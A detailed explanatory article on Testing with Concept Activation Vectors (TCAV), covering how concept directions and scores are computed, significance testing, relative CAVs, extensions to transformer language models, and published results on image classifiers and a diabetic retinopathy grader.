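# Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), from image classifiers to language models

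## What was TCAV made to do?

Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) measures how much a concept chosen by a user matters to a neural network's predictions. The usual example is a network that recognises zebras in photographs. To test whether stripes matter to it, a user collects a few dozen pictures of striped things and some random pictures, and runs both sets through the network. TCAV uses the resulting activations to find a direction that represents "striped" inside the network. It then calculates the share of zebra pictures, from 0 to 1, for which a small push in that direction would raise the network's score for "zebra". Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced the method for image classifiers in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, and the conference version followed in 2018. Researchers have since applied it to models that process text.

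### Inside an image classifier

An image classifier passes a picture's pixel values through a series of layers. Each layer does arithmetic on the numbers it receives and passes the results to the next. The numbers that a layer produces for one picture are its activations. They can be treated as the coordinates of a point, just as three coordinates fix a point in a room. The late layers of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, produce a 7-by-7 grid with 2,048 numbers in each cell, or 100,352 coordinates in total. A space with that many dimensions is impossible to picture, but it still has distances and directions, and TCAV uses only those.

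The last layer produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class, such as "zebra" or "horse". The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Explanations usually work with the logits, because a drop in the "horse" logit alone can raise the probability of "zebra". In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) searched for the artificial image that a network would rate highest for a class. Maximising the logit gave recognisable pictures, but maximising the probability did not work nearly as well.

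The derivative of the zebra logit with respect to a pixel is the change in the logit divided by the change in the pixel, for a very small change. The gradient is the full list of these derivatives, one for each pixel, and a single backward pass through the network computes all of them. We can also take the gradient with respect to the activations of a middle layer. It then points in the direction in which the zebra logit increases fastest from this picture's activations.

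The last ingredient is a linear classifier, one of the simplest models that can learn to sort points into two groups. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and assigns the point to one group if the sum passes a threshold. This puts a flat boundary between the groups, and the weights form an arrow perpendicular to it. TCAV trains the classifier to separate the activations of striped pictures from those of random pictures, so the arrow points from the random side to the striped side. Kim and colleagues call this arrow a concept activation vector, or CAV. Finally, TCAV checks for each zebra picture whether the zebra logit rises or falls as the activations move along the CAV.

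### Saliency maps and their limits

When TCAV appeared, saliency maps were among the most popular ways to explain an image classifier. Simonyan and colleagues computed theirs from the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels. If the score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the pixels with large weights would be the important ones. A deep network doesn't compute a weighted sum of pixels, but near any one image a weighted sum approximates its score, with the derivatives as weights. The map shows the size of the derivative at each pixel, or the largest size across the colour channels if the image is in colour. Small changes to the brightest pixels affect the score most.

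These maps do carry information. Simonyan and colleagues used them to draw boxes around objects in a public competition, with a network trained only on labels for whole images. All five of the network's guesses were wrong in 46.4% of cases, compared with 29.9% for the winning system, which was trained on object locations.

A saliency map shows which part of an image affected the classification, but not which feature of that part mattered. If the zebra's flank lights up, the cause could be the stripes, the outline or the contrast with the grass. Kim and colleagues object that each map explains only one picture, so anyone who wants a conclusion about zebras in general has to look through many maps and form an impression. They also object that users can't choose which concept a map picks up. They give the example of two cat photographs, with the ears brighter in one map than in the other, and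 ask how anyone could tell from this how important ears are for "cat". They also cite work in which maps from networks with random weights looked much like maps from the trained network. When they tested saliency maps on people, the results were poor.

TCAV still uses gradients, but it takes them along a direction the user defines instead of with respect to individual pixels.

### Four goals and two spaces

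Kim and colleagues set four goals for TCAV. *Accessibility* means that the user needs little or no expertise in machine learning. *Customization* means that the user can test any concept, including one that nobody thought of when the network was trained. *Plug-in readiness* means that the method works on a trained network without retraining or modifying it. Building an interpretable model from the start would be little help to someone who already has a good model. *Global quantification* means that the method gives one number for a whole class of inputs, whereas a saliency map gives a separate picture for each input.

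Users define a concept by giving examples of it. To define "curly", a user can gather pictures of hairstyles and textures, and for some concepts in the paper 30 images from a search engine were enough. This makes the method easy to use, but the user has to think of the right concept and find pictures that share it and little else. TCAV won't reveal that a network relies on a concept nobody thought to test.

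Kim and colleagues describe interpretation as a translation between two vector spaces. The machine's space, E_m, has axes such as pixel values and neuron activations. The human space, E_h, has axes that stand for the concepts people think in, though the researchers acknowledge that nobody knows the full set. An interpretation is a function g: E_m → E_h, and if g is linear, they call it linear interpretability. They accept that g may fail on some inputs and will never cover every human concept. E_h is best read as a metaphor, since no step of the method measures it. People's concepts enter the method only through the pictures they choose, so the quality of a CAV is limited by those examples.

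### Where the idea came from

Two earlier lines of work had made it plausible that a direction could stand for a concept. In one, *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) trained linear classifiers, called probes, on the activations of each layer of an image classifier. Alain and Bengio compared probes to thermometers placed throughout the network, since a probe measures the model without affecting it. In ResNet-50, the probes' error rate at predicting the image's class fell at almost every step, from 99% at the input to 31% at the last layer they measured. Alain and Bengio noted that probes could also test more generally whether a part of the model contains any information about a given factor.

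The other line is older and comes from language. Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*, trained a simple network to predict the neighbours of each word in news text, which gave every word a vector. Subtracting the vector for "Spain" from the one for "Madrid" and adding "France" gives a vector whose nearest word is "Paris", so something like "capital of" behaved as a direction. How well this works depends on the relation and the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe, another set of word vectors, reached 75% accuracy on analogy tests of this type but fell below 30% on a larger and more varied set. The claim that some concepts are directions is well supported, but it doesn't guarantee that any given concept is one.

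A CAV is in effect a probe for a single concept. A probe alone does not use the network's output, but Kim and colleagues added the derivative of that output along the CAV.

### Transformer language models

Later work applied concept vectors to transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this processing from a viewpoint it credits to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). Each position in the sequence starts with a vector for its token, and each layer adds to these vectors in two steps. Attention adds information from other positions, and a feedforward network adds the result of processing each position separately.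 The running total at a position is called its residual stream. Researchers can also add a concept vector to the stream from outside, which is called steering. This is the same form of operation that the layers perform.

An image classifier produces one point per layer for each picture, while a transformer produces one per layer for every token. Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), has 32 layers, and a text of 100 tokens produces 100 points in a 4,096-dimensional space at each layer. To build a concept vector, a researcher has to choose which of these points to use.

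Some transformers, such as those based on BERT, classify text. BERT learns by filling in hidden words and can use the context on both sides of a position. Developers turn it into a classifier by adding a small output layer with one logit per class, such as "toxic" and "not toxic", and training it further. This is close to the zebra case. In models that generate text, such as the GPT family, each position can use only itself and earlier positions. Only the final position has access to the whole input, so the model predicts the next token from there, with one logit for every token in the vocabulary. It picks a token, appends it and repeats the process. TCAV fits such a model less neatly because it has no fixed list of classes and no set of inputs belonging to each.

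### Encoded, used, changed

Three questions about a concept are easy to confuse: whether the activations encode it, whether the output depends on it, and what happens if someone changes it.

A probe tests whether a layer encodes some information, but success on this test is easier to achieve than it seems. Alain and Bengio tried probes on a small network for handwritten digits before training it, when its weights were still random. The probes' error still fell from 8% to 2%, because the untrained layers had made the digits easier to identify.

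Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) showed in *Amnesic Probing* that how accurately a probe can read a property from BERT's activations can be a poor guide to how much BERT uses that property. A linear probe could tell from a word's activation whether the word began a phrase with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. They then deleted from BERT's final activations every direction that let a linear classifier do this, and BERT's accuracy at predicting the word stayed at 94%. Broad parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) were also easy to read, at 92% accuracy, but deleting them lowered word prediction to 62%, while deleting as many random directions left it at 90%. However, the deletion came at the end of the network, and BERT may well have used phrase boundaries earlier, as Elazar and colleagues suggest.

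TCAV's derivative measures dependence in a narrow sense. It is the slope of the logit in the concept's direction, taken at the input's activations. This slope is reliable only for very small steps, but real changes are large, and the logit may level off or reverse along the way. Pushing the activations towards "striped" is also different from painting stripes on a horse, which may alter much else inside the network.

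Recent results on language models support the same conclusion. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, took 50 concepts in four models and measured how much a push along a concept's direction makes words for that concept more likely. The effect was 84% smaller where the rest of the model was insensitive to movement in that direction, and 95% smaller where the preceding text made the concept's words unlikely. In some contexts, a push in the same direction made the concept *less* likely. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) tested medical questions and found no correlation between a probe's confidence on a case and the effect of steering on it (r = −0.002). In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (2026), however, adding a probe's direction could change a model's description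 of a street scene as expected and leave the rest accurate.

TCAV computes how a model's output would respond to an infinitesimal change but never makes that change, so Kim and colleagues describe it loosely when they class it among methods that perturb inputs and observe the response. A high score for stripes means that, for most zebra pictures, the zebra logit increases in the "striped" direction. Finding out whether the network would still recognise a zebra without its stripes requires a separate test.

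## How is a TCAV score computed?

Each TCAV score is for one concept, one layer and one class. Testing stripes at three layers for both zebras and horses therefore requires six scores. For each score, the network has to supply only its activations at the chosen layer and the gradient of one logit.

### Examples and activations

The analyst starts with a set P_C of examples of the concept C and a set N of reference examples, which are usually random. A separate set, X_k, contains inputs from the class k whose logit is being tested. For stripes and zebras, *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a tutorial for the open-source software library Captum, uses 120 striped pictures, 120 random ImageNet pictures and 50 zebra pictures. The zebra pictures are not used to find the "striped" direction, and the random set should not contain any of them.

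Random pictures are easy to get, but someone has to find or label the examples of a concept. A typical concept in Broden, a widely used labelled dataset, has about 50 examples, according to *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025).

The next step is to split the network at the chosen layer. The function f covers everything up to that layer, so f(x) is the list of m activations that the layer produces for an input x. The function h covers the rest of the network and maps any list of activations a to the logit of class k, so the logit for x is h(f(x)). Kim and colleagues write f_l and h_{l,k} for layer l and class k, but the subscripts are unnecessary as long as the layer and class stay fixed.

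If the layer's activations form a grid, as they usually do in an image classifier, TCAV flattens the grid into one list. The analyst runs the concept examples and the reference examples through f and stores each result with a label for the set it came from.

### From a classifier to a direction

The linear classifier computes w·a + b for each point a and assigns the point to the concept group if the result is positive. The list w contains m weights, b is a constant, and the dot product w·a is w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w_m a_m. Training finds values of w and b that classify as many examples as possible correctly.

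The original TCAV code uses a linear support vector machine by default, according to Wenkmann and Garreau. Training penalizes this classifier for every example on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The code also offers logistic regression, which converts w·a + b into a probability and fits that to the labels. Later researchers proposed simpler estimates, such as subtracting the average activation of the reference examples from that of the concept examples.

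The weights w form the arrow perpendicular to the boundary, and dividing them by their length ‖w‖ gives the CAV:

v = w / ‖w‖

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the classifier has learned the rule 4a₁ + 3a₂ − 5 > 0. Dividing the weights (4, 3) by their length, √(16 + 9) = 5, gives the CAV (0.8, 0.6). The constant −5 affects the boundary's position but not the CAV. Because every CAV has length 1, a step of a given size covers the same distance along any of them.

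Before using a CAV, the analyst should check that the classifier works on examples it has not seen. Accuracy on the training examples doesn't show this, because with 240 pictures and 100,352 coordinates, a flat boundary can separate almost any two groups, even random ones. Kim and colleagues measured accuracy on a held-out set one third the size of the training set. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) report that these classifiers typically reach 80–95% accuracy, and they focused on CAVs with at least 90% on held-out examples.

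### From a direction to a score

The conceptual sensitivity S(x) is the rate at which the logit changes when the activations of x move along the CAV. For a step of size ε, the change in the logit divided by the step is

[h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x))] / ε

and S(x) is the limit of this ratio as ε shrinks to zero. Nobody has to take the steps in practice, because the limit is equal to a dot product:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

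Here ∇h(f(x)) is the gradient of the logit with respect to the layer's m activations, evaluated at the activations of x. It doesn't depend on the CAV, so an analyst with 50 zebra pictures needs 50 backward passes and can reuse the gradients for any number of concepts at that layer.

The TCAV score is then the share of the class's inputs with a positive sensitivity:

TCAV score = |{x in X_k : S(x) > 0}| / |X_k|

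The vertical bars mean the number of inputs in the set. Kim and colleagues take X_k to be all inputs with the label k, including zebras that the network mistakes for something else. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (Brown, 2023) uses the inputs that the network assigns to the class. The two sets can differ considerably if the network makes many mistakes.

Software may also use a different formula for S(x). Captum's tutorial uses integrated gradients, which averages the gradient over several points between a baseline and the input instead of taking it at the input alone. Two programs can therefore give different scores for the same network, CAV and pictures.

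### A worked example

Take the layer with two activations and the CAV v = (0.8, 0.6). Let the rest of the network multiply the activations, so that the logit is h(a) = a₁·a₂. The derivative of this product with respect to a₁ is a₂, and the derivative with respect to a₂ is a₁. The gradient is therefore (a₂, a₁), and the sensitivity is 0.8a₂ + 0.6a₁. Suppose that the class has four inputs:

| Activations f(x) | Gradient ∇h | Sensitivity S(x) | Positive? |
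| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 2) | (2, 1) | 1.6 + 0.6 = 2.2 | yes |
| (2, −1) | (−1, 2) | −0.8 + 1.2 = 0.4 | yes |
| (−1, 0.5) | (0.5, −1) | 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 | no |
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4 | yes |

Three of the four sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.75.

The input with a sensitivity of 0.4 counts as much as the one with 2.2. If the 2.2 became 22, the score would still be 0.75. If the 0.4 became −0.1, a much smaller change, the score would drop to 0.5.

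Kim and colleagues chose to count signs because the result is easy to interpret, and they note that other measures could take the size of the sensitivities into account. One is the average sensitivity, which Brown calls the magnitude TCAV score. In the example it is 3.8 / 4 = 0.95. Captum's documentation, *Concept-based Interpretability*, uses a similar name for a different formula, the sum of the positive sensitivities divided by the sum of the absolute values of all sensitivities. This gives 4.0 / 4.2, which is also about 0.95, but only by coincidence. If the 2.2 were 22, the average would be 5.9, while the ratio, which can never exceed 1, would be 0.99. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, propose a smooth count instead, in which a sensitivity close to zero adds about one half.

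Counting signs helps when comparing layers, because the typical size of activations and gradients varies from layer to layer, and raw sensitivities vary with it. Multiplying all the sensitivities at a layer by the same positive number doesn't change the TCAV score.

The derivative describes only the effect of a very small step, as the input (−1, 0.5) shows. Its logit is −0.5 and its sensitivity is negative, so a very small step along the CAV lowers the logit. But a full step of length 1 leads to the activations (−0.2, 1.1) and raises the logit to −0.22. Along the way, the logit first falls, then rises, returning to its starting value after a step of about 0.42. TCAV counts this input as a "no" because it uses only the slope at the starting point.

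### Layers that give only 0 or 1

In the worked example, the sensitivities differ because the gradient (a₂, a₁) depends on the input. If the rest of the network were linear, for example h(a) = 3a₁ − 2a₂, the gradient would be (3, −2) for every input. Every sensitivity would then be 3 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = 1.2, and the TCAV score would be 1. With h(a) = 3a₁ − 5a₂, every sensitivity would be −0.6 and the score would be 0.

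The same holds for a layer of any size. If h(a) = u·a + c, where u is a fixed list of weights and c is a constant, then ∇h = u at every point and S(x) = u·v for every x. S(x) therefore has the same sign for every input, so a single CAV can only produce a score of 0 or 1.

The last convolutional block of ResNet-50, the network from the previous section, is a layer like this. The network averages the block's output and then applies one set of weights to get the logits. Both operations are linear, so Nicolson and colleagues left this block out of their TCAV experiments, along with the corresponding layer of their own smaller networks.

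Earlier layers can give intermediate scores because non-linear operations follow them. The most common is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A small change to a negative number has no effect on the output because the ReLU still sets it to zero. Different pictures make different numbers negative, so the gradient varies between pictures.

A score of 1 is therefore much weaker evidence at the last layer than at an earlier one. At an earlier layer, it means that 50 zebra pictures with 50 different gradients all had positive sensitivities. At the last layer, all 50 pictures have the same sensitivity, so the score is 1 whenever that one number is positive. An average over several CAVs can still lie between 0 and 1 there, but it measures only how many of the CAVs had a positive sensitivity, not how the zebra pictures differ.

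### What the number means

A score near 1 means a small step towards the concept raises the class's logit for almost all of the class's inputs. A score near 0 usually means the step lowers the logit for almost all of them. A score near 0.5 means the inputs are split about evenly between the two. *Navigating Neural Space* (2022) treats 0.5 as the sign of minimal influence and reports each score's distance from it, so scores of 0.1 and 0.9 both become 0.4.

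According to *Detecting Concepts*, a textbook chapter on the method, a score of 0.8 means that the concept has a positive influence on 80% of the predictions for the class. It doesn't mean that stripes, for example, account for 80% of the zebra logit. A score of 0.9 for stripes and 0.6 for dots also doesn't show that stripes have the larger effect, since the sensitivities behind the 0.9 could all be tiny.

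A score near 0.5 is also ambiguous. If the logit hardly depends on the concept, the sensitivities may be very small, with more or less random signs, and the score will be close to 0.5. But the score will also be close to 0.5 if stripes strongly raise the logit for half of the pictures and strongly lower it for the other half. Wenkmann and Garreau describe such a score as "no consistent effect", which covers both cases. A histogram of the sensitivities would show which case applies.

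Schnoor and colleagues point out that a sensitivity of exactly zero counts as not positive. For example, if h(a) = 3a₁ − 4a₂ and the CAV is (0.8, 0.6), the sensitivity is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0 for every input, so moving towards the concept does not change the logit. The TCAV score is then 0, the same as for a concept that lowers the logit for every input.

### Testing a score against chance

Training a linear classifier on any two sets of pictures produces a direction, even if both sets are random. A direction from random sets may have a high TCAV score by chance, so Kim and colleagues added a significance test.

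The analyst keeps the concept examples, draws a new set of reference examples and trains a new CAV. Kim and colleagues typically repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 TCAV scores for the same concept, layer and class. If the concept is meaningful to the network, the scores should be consistent from run to run. Their average is the multi-run TCAV score:

T_multi = (T₁ + T₂ + … + T_s) / s

where s is the number of runs and T_j is the score from run j.

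A two-sided t-test then checks whether the average differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. It is two-sided because a concept can matter by lowering the logit as well as by raising it. The test statistic is

t = (T_multi − 0.5) / (d / √s)

where d is the standard deviation of the scores. Ten runs with an average of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.15 give t = 0.25 / 0.047, or about 5.3. From t and the number of runs, the analyst obtains a p-value: the probability of an average at least this far from 0.5 if the true average were 0.5.

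Kim and colleagues also apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold α by the number of hypotheses. They set this number to 2, so the usual threshold of 0.05 becomes 0.025. For ten runs, t must then be above about 2.7 or below about −2.7 for significance, and the example easily meets this condition.

A significant result can still be small. With 500 runs and the same standard deviation, an average of only 0.52 would pass the test. Every run uses the same concept examples, so the test accounts for chance in the choice of random pictures but can't reveal a poor choice of striped ones.

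A score of 0.5 is a natural baseline because random CAVs should score 0.5 on average. Suppose an analyst trains a CAV to separate two random sets, A and B. Swapping A and B reverses the CAV and changes the sign of every sensitivity, so a score of 0.7 becomes 0.3 (provided that no sensitivity is exactly zero). The order of the sets is arbitrary, so scores above and below 0.5 should balance out, though the average in a finite experiment may be somewhat different.

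Nicolson and colleagues measure this baseline instead of assuming it. They train 30 CAVs for each concept, using the same concept examples but a different random set each time, and they also train random CAVs on pairs of random sets. They then compare the average concept score with the average random score using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups of scores to have different variances, and require p < 0.01. They use the average random score as the baseline for interpretation. It is often very close to 0.5, and the two versions of the test then have nearly the same null hypothesis.

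The comparison with random concepts is also built into some tools. *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV*, a guide from Google's PAIR research group, includes an example that tests whether mentions of music affect a classifier that detects positive sentiment. The tool marks the result as not statistically significant because it did not differ significantly from the results for concepts made of random texts.

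Captum's tutorial uses a slightly different method. A classifier with two groups has only one weight vector, so the library uses w for one group and −w for the other. Each run yields a pair of scores, such as 0.98 for stripes (49 of the 50 zebras) and 0.02 for the random pictures. The tutorial trains four CAVs for stripes, each against a different random set, and uses a t-test with a significance threshold of 0.05 to compare the four stripe scores with the four random scores.

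But each of these random scores is just 1 minus the striped score from the same run. The comparison therefore amounts to testing four striped scores against 0.5 while counting them as eight results, which makes t larger by a factor of √2. This makes little difference for a clear case like stripes and zebras, but it could make a borderline concept pass the threshold. As a check, the tutorial also runs three pairs of random sets through the same procedure, and these give a much higher p-value.

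### Relative CAVs

Random reference pictures are a poor choice for comparing the importance of two similar concepts. A CAV for brown hair and a CAV for black hair, each trained against random pictures, will point in similar directions because both sets of examples show hair and most of the random pictures do not. Kim and colleagues note that CAVs for related concepts are often far from perpendicular, and introduced relative CAVs to make finer distinctions.

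A relative CAV uses examples of a second concept, D, in place of the random pictures. The classifier learns to separate f(P_C) from f(P_D), and the resulting vector, v_{C,D}, points from D towards C. Features that both sets share, such as the presence of hair, do little to separate them and should largely drop out of the vector. The rest of the calculation stays the same. The dot product f(x)·v_{C,D} can also place a picture on a scale between the two concepts, with higher values for pictures closer to C.

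With more than two concepts, the analyst separates each one from all the rest. For example, to get a relative CAV for stripes among striped, dotted and meshed textures, the analyst uses the striped pictures as concept examples and the dotted and meshed pictures combined as reference examples. Similarly, Captum's tutorial trains one classifier on sets of striped, zigzagged and dotted pictures, which gives one weight vector for each texture.

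A relative score is narrower than an ordinary one because it only compares two concepts. Suppose that each direction is a difference between average activations, without scaling to length 1. The direction from dots to stripes is then the direction from random pictures to stripes minus the direction from random pictures to dots, and the sensitivities subtract in the same way. If the sensitivity is −0.1 for stripes and −0.5 for dots, the relative sensitivity is −0.1 − (−0.5) = 0.4. It is positive even though a small step from the input's activations in either of the original directions lowers the logit.

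A high relative score for stripes therefore means that, for most inputs, a very small step from "dotted" toward "striped" would raise the logit. It doesn't show that stripes raise the logit compared with ordinary pictures. The distinction matters for the published results because Kim and colleagues used relative CAVs in many experiments, including the one on stripes and zebras.

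## What did TCAV find in image classifiers?

Kim and colleagues applied TCAV to two widely used networks, GoogLeNet and Inception V3, which sort photographs into the classes of ImageNet, a large labelled collection. They also applied it to four networks they trained for a controlled test, and to a medical model that grades eye disease. For the two public networks, they tested the concepts of colour, texture, objects, gender and race, with example images from labelled datasets and an image search engine.

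### Checking that a CAV resembles its concept

A TCAV score for stripes means little if the CAV doesn't point towards stripes, so Kim and colleagues first inspected the CAVs. In one check, they sorted new pictures by cosine similarity to a CAV, which puts the pictures whose activations lie closest to the CAV's direction first. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a CAV for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because of the suits and ties in the CEO pictures. When they sorted neckties by a CAV for "model women", the top three all showed women wearing neckties.

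The pictures least similar to a CAV can be informative too. In an earlier draft of the paper, those least similar to a "striped" CAV had checked or knitted patterns. The researchers had trained this CAV against checked and knitted pictures, so it pointed away from those textures as well as towards stripes.

Another check, called empirical deep dream, starts from a random image and changes the pixels step by step so that the activations move further along the CAV. CAVs for knitted textures and corgis produced recognisable knitting and corgi faces. In the draft, textures were easiest to recognise at a middle layer and harder to recognise in later layers. The zebra CAVs also produced textures that looked like water, trees and grass. Kim and colleagues attribute these to the backgrounds of zebra photographs, so a CAV can pick up other features of its examples besides the concept.

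Both checks rely on a person to judge whether a few pictures look right. They can expose a bad CAV, but neither uses a class logit, so they can't show that a concept affects the network's predictions.

Kim and colleagues also measured how accurately the linear classifiers used to derive the CAVs separated each concept from related ones, such as stripes from zigzags and dots, at each layer. On held-out pictures, accuracy was high at many layers. For colours it was high throughout the network, while for more abstract concepts, such as objects, it increased towards the later layers. This fits earlier evidence that early layers detect simple features and later layers combine them. As with any probe, high accuracy does not show that the network's output depends on the concept.

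### Expected and unexpected associations

Many of the scores for GoogLeNet and Inception V3 matched common sense. Red was important for fire engines, stripes for zebras and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. These scores come from relative CAVs, so they compare red with other colours and stripes with other textures.

The researchers tested the dumbbell class with only 30 pictures per concept, collected from a search engine, and "arms" scored higher than the other concepts. Earlier work with deep dream had hinted at this link, because a picture generated to look like a dumbbell also showed an arm holding it. TCAV measured the link with a score calculated from photographs of dumbbells, rather than relying on an impression of a generated picture.

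Some classes had high scores for gender or race concepts, although nobody had trained the networks on these categories. The "female" concept was highly relevant to the class "apron". A concept for race had a high score for "ping-pong ball", which agrees with a qualitative finding by Stock and Cisse. Finding out whether the network overlooks aprons on men would require a test on pictures of men in aprons, because the "apron" score doesn't measure this.

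The race score became stronger towards the final layer, whereas stripes already influenced the zebra logit at earlier layers. Part of this pattern could be an artefact. Both networks end like ResNet-50, so each CAV at the last block can only score 0 or 1.

In the earlier draft, Kim and colleagues actually added the CAV to the activations and recorded how often the probability of the class increased. Some of the associations they found were less obvious. Adding "baby" tended to make "school bus" more probable, and adding "red" did the same for "cucumber". When the researchers looked at the pictures, they found young children in or in front of some of the buses, and tomatoes and other red vegetables next to some of the cucumbers. These explanations are plausible, but the researchers proposed them after seeing the results. Nobody knows independently how much GoogLeNet depends on babies to recognise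 a school bus, or on red to recognise a fire engine, so we can only check these scores against intuition.

### False positives

TCAV also gave high scores to some concepts that should be irrelevant. "Dotted" scored high for zebras, but the significance test removed this result. In the draft, "lace-like" also scored high, and a comparison with random CAVs filtered it out.

Even CAVs trained on random pictures often scored high for zebras. Kim and colleagues explain that some directions in a layer are closely aligned with "zebra", and a random direction will usually have a small component along them. The score depends only on the sign, so a small component can be enough to make it high.

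The 2018 paper describes a test against a fixed score of 0.5, but the released code compares the concept's scores with those of random CAVs. Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021), in *Best of both worlds*, point out the inconsistency after consulting the paper's authors. (Kim worked on both papers.)

They also show that a concept can pass the test without being useful for the task. They trained a small network to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. The bars were red or green, but colour was unrelated to orientation. The network classified every test picture correctly, yet its activations still encoded colour, and TCAV found a significant effect of colour at two of the three layers. The network was less sensitive to colour than to orientation, but a small effect can pass the test if its sign is consistent.

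### The caption experiment

The strongest evidence in the 2018 paper comes from networks where Kim and colleagues independently knew something about what mattered for classification. They took pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers and wrote a caption at the bottom of each. Every caption named the correct class when there was no noise, while 30% noise meant that each caption had a 30% chance of being replaced with a random word, such as "rabbit".

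The researchers trained four networks, each with a different level of caption noise. Without noise, the caption and the object are equally good clues, and a network can learn to use either or both. As the noise increases, the caption becomes less reliable, so learning what a cucumber looks like helps the network more.

Kim and colleagues tested each network on pictures without captions to find out which clue it had learned to use. A network that stayed accurate could recognise the object, and one that lost accuracy had depended on the caption. This is only an approximate ground truth, because a network that does well without captions may still rely mainly on the caption when there is one. A network that does badly may also be reacting partly to the unfamiliar empty space where the caption used to be.

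The researchers then built two CAVs for each class. For the image concept, they used pictures of the class. For the caption concept, they kept the caption and randomly shuffled all the other pixels, which made the object unrecognizable.

For cabs, accuracy without captions and the TCAV score for the image concept were both high at every noise level. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions increased with the noise level, which suggests that the networks trained on reliable captions had learned less about the vegetable itself. The TCAV score for the image concept also increased.

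Kim and colleagues conclude that the scores closely match the ground truth, but only in showing which of two concepts matters more and whether a concept's importance rises or falls from network to network. The setting was also unusually easy, because the researchers knew both candidate concepts in advance and could produce clean examples of each. Someone studying GoogLeNet has neither advantage. Later controlled tests with synthetic birds addressed a different problem, how to choose the direction that represents a concept.

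### A similar test with letter tags

In *Visual-TCAV*, De Santis, Campi and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment on the same three classes and got a less favourable result. They tagged pictures with a letter in a coloured square (Z for zebras, T for taxis and C for cucumbers), placed at a random position, instead of a caption. They trained five networks, with tags on 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the pictures. They then tested each network on 200 pictures per class with the wrong tags, such as taxis with a Z. If accuracy stayed high, the network relied more on the object than on the tag.

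Accuracy fell as the share of tagged training pictures rose. It fell fastest for cucumbers, which carried a T in this test, and the networks mostly misclassified them as taxis. The Z had little effect. The network trained only on tagged pictures classified any picture without a C or a T as a zebra, even if it had no Z.

For the network trained without tags, TCAV correctly gave high scores to the objects and scores of 0.5 or lower to the tags. For the other networks, it gave high scores to both, even where accuracy on the wrongly tagged pictures had dropped. De Santis and colleagues attribute this to the fact that TCAV counts signs and ignores how much each concept raises the logit.

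If a network uses both clues, two high scores are not strictly wrong, because each concept raises the logit. But they don't show that the concepts matter equally. This defence of the scores is weaker for the network trained only on tagged pictures, which had trouble recognising the objects at all.

The choice of layer may also have made TCAV perform worse. De Santis and colleagues compared TCAV with their own method, which they applied to the last convolutional layer. The networks average that layer's output. If the TCAV scores came from the same layer and only a linear step followed the average, each CAV could score only 0 or 1. An earlier layer might have separated the two concepts better. Even so, the experiment shows that the good ranking in the caption test doesn't hold for every network with two competing clues.

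### Saliency maps shown to people

Kim and colleagues also used the caption networks to test whether people could get the same information from saliency maps. They recruited 50 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and used two of the four networks, those with 0% and 100% caption noise. Each worker did six tasks on a single network, one for each combination of the three classes and two types of saliency map.

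In each task, the worker saw four pictures with their maps, then rated the importance of the image and of the caption on 10-point scales and their own confidence on a 5-point scale. The workers identified the more important concept only 52% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

In more than half the conditions, the workers either rated the two concepts about equally or rated the wrong one higher. They were about as likely to feel very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one type of map led workers to the correct concept, the other type did not.

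This is good evidence that these maps didn't help these workers with this task, but it doesn't show that TCAV would have helped them, because they never saw TCAV scores. The researchers read the TCAV results themselves and compared them with the ground truth. A fair comparison would have given a second group of workers the scores for the image and the caption. Those workers would probably have done well, since they would only have had to pick the larger number, so the main thing to test is whether the scores are right.

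*Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, a later review by Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), gives a different account on two points, and the original 2018 paper is the better guide on both. According to the review, users who received TCAV scores could almost always tell which concept the network used, but the 2018 paper reports no such test. The review also gives 52% as the share of users who were correct with saliency maps, whereas in the 2018 paper it is the share of answers that were correct.

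Schrouff and colleagues later combined TCAV with integrated gradients to explain individual predictions as well as whole classes. They report that the combined method was more useful in a user study than no explanation or an explanation of the whole class alone.

### Diabetic retinopathy

In the medical case, a model grades photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, a treatable complication of diabetes that damages the retina and can cause blindness. The grades run from level 0, no disease, to level 4, the most severe form. In slides for the 2018 conference, Kim and colleagues give the model's accuracy as 85%. Doctors grade the disease by looking for signs such as tiny bulges in the blood vessels (microaneurysms), bleeding or the growth of new vessels. TCAV can test whether the model is sensitive to the same signs.

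At level 4, where the model was accurate, the scores largely agreed with medical practice. They were high for signs that a medical expert assigned to this level and low for one that she did not. One of the signs she assigned to it was scarring from laser treatment. Sensitivity to these scars matches the doctors' grading, but it means the model is partly detecting past treatment, which would not help it find severe disease in people who have never seen an eye doctor.

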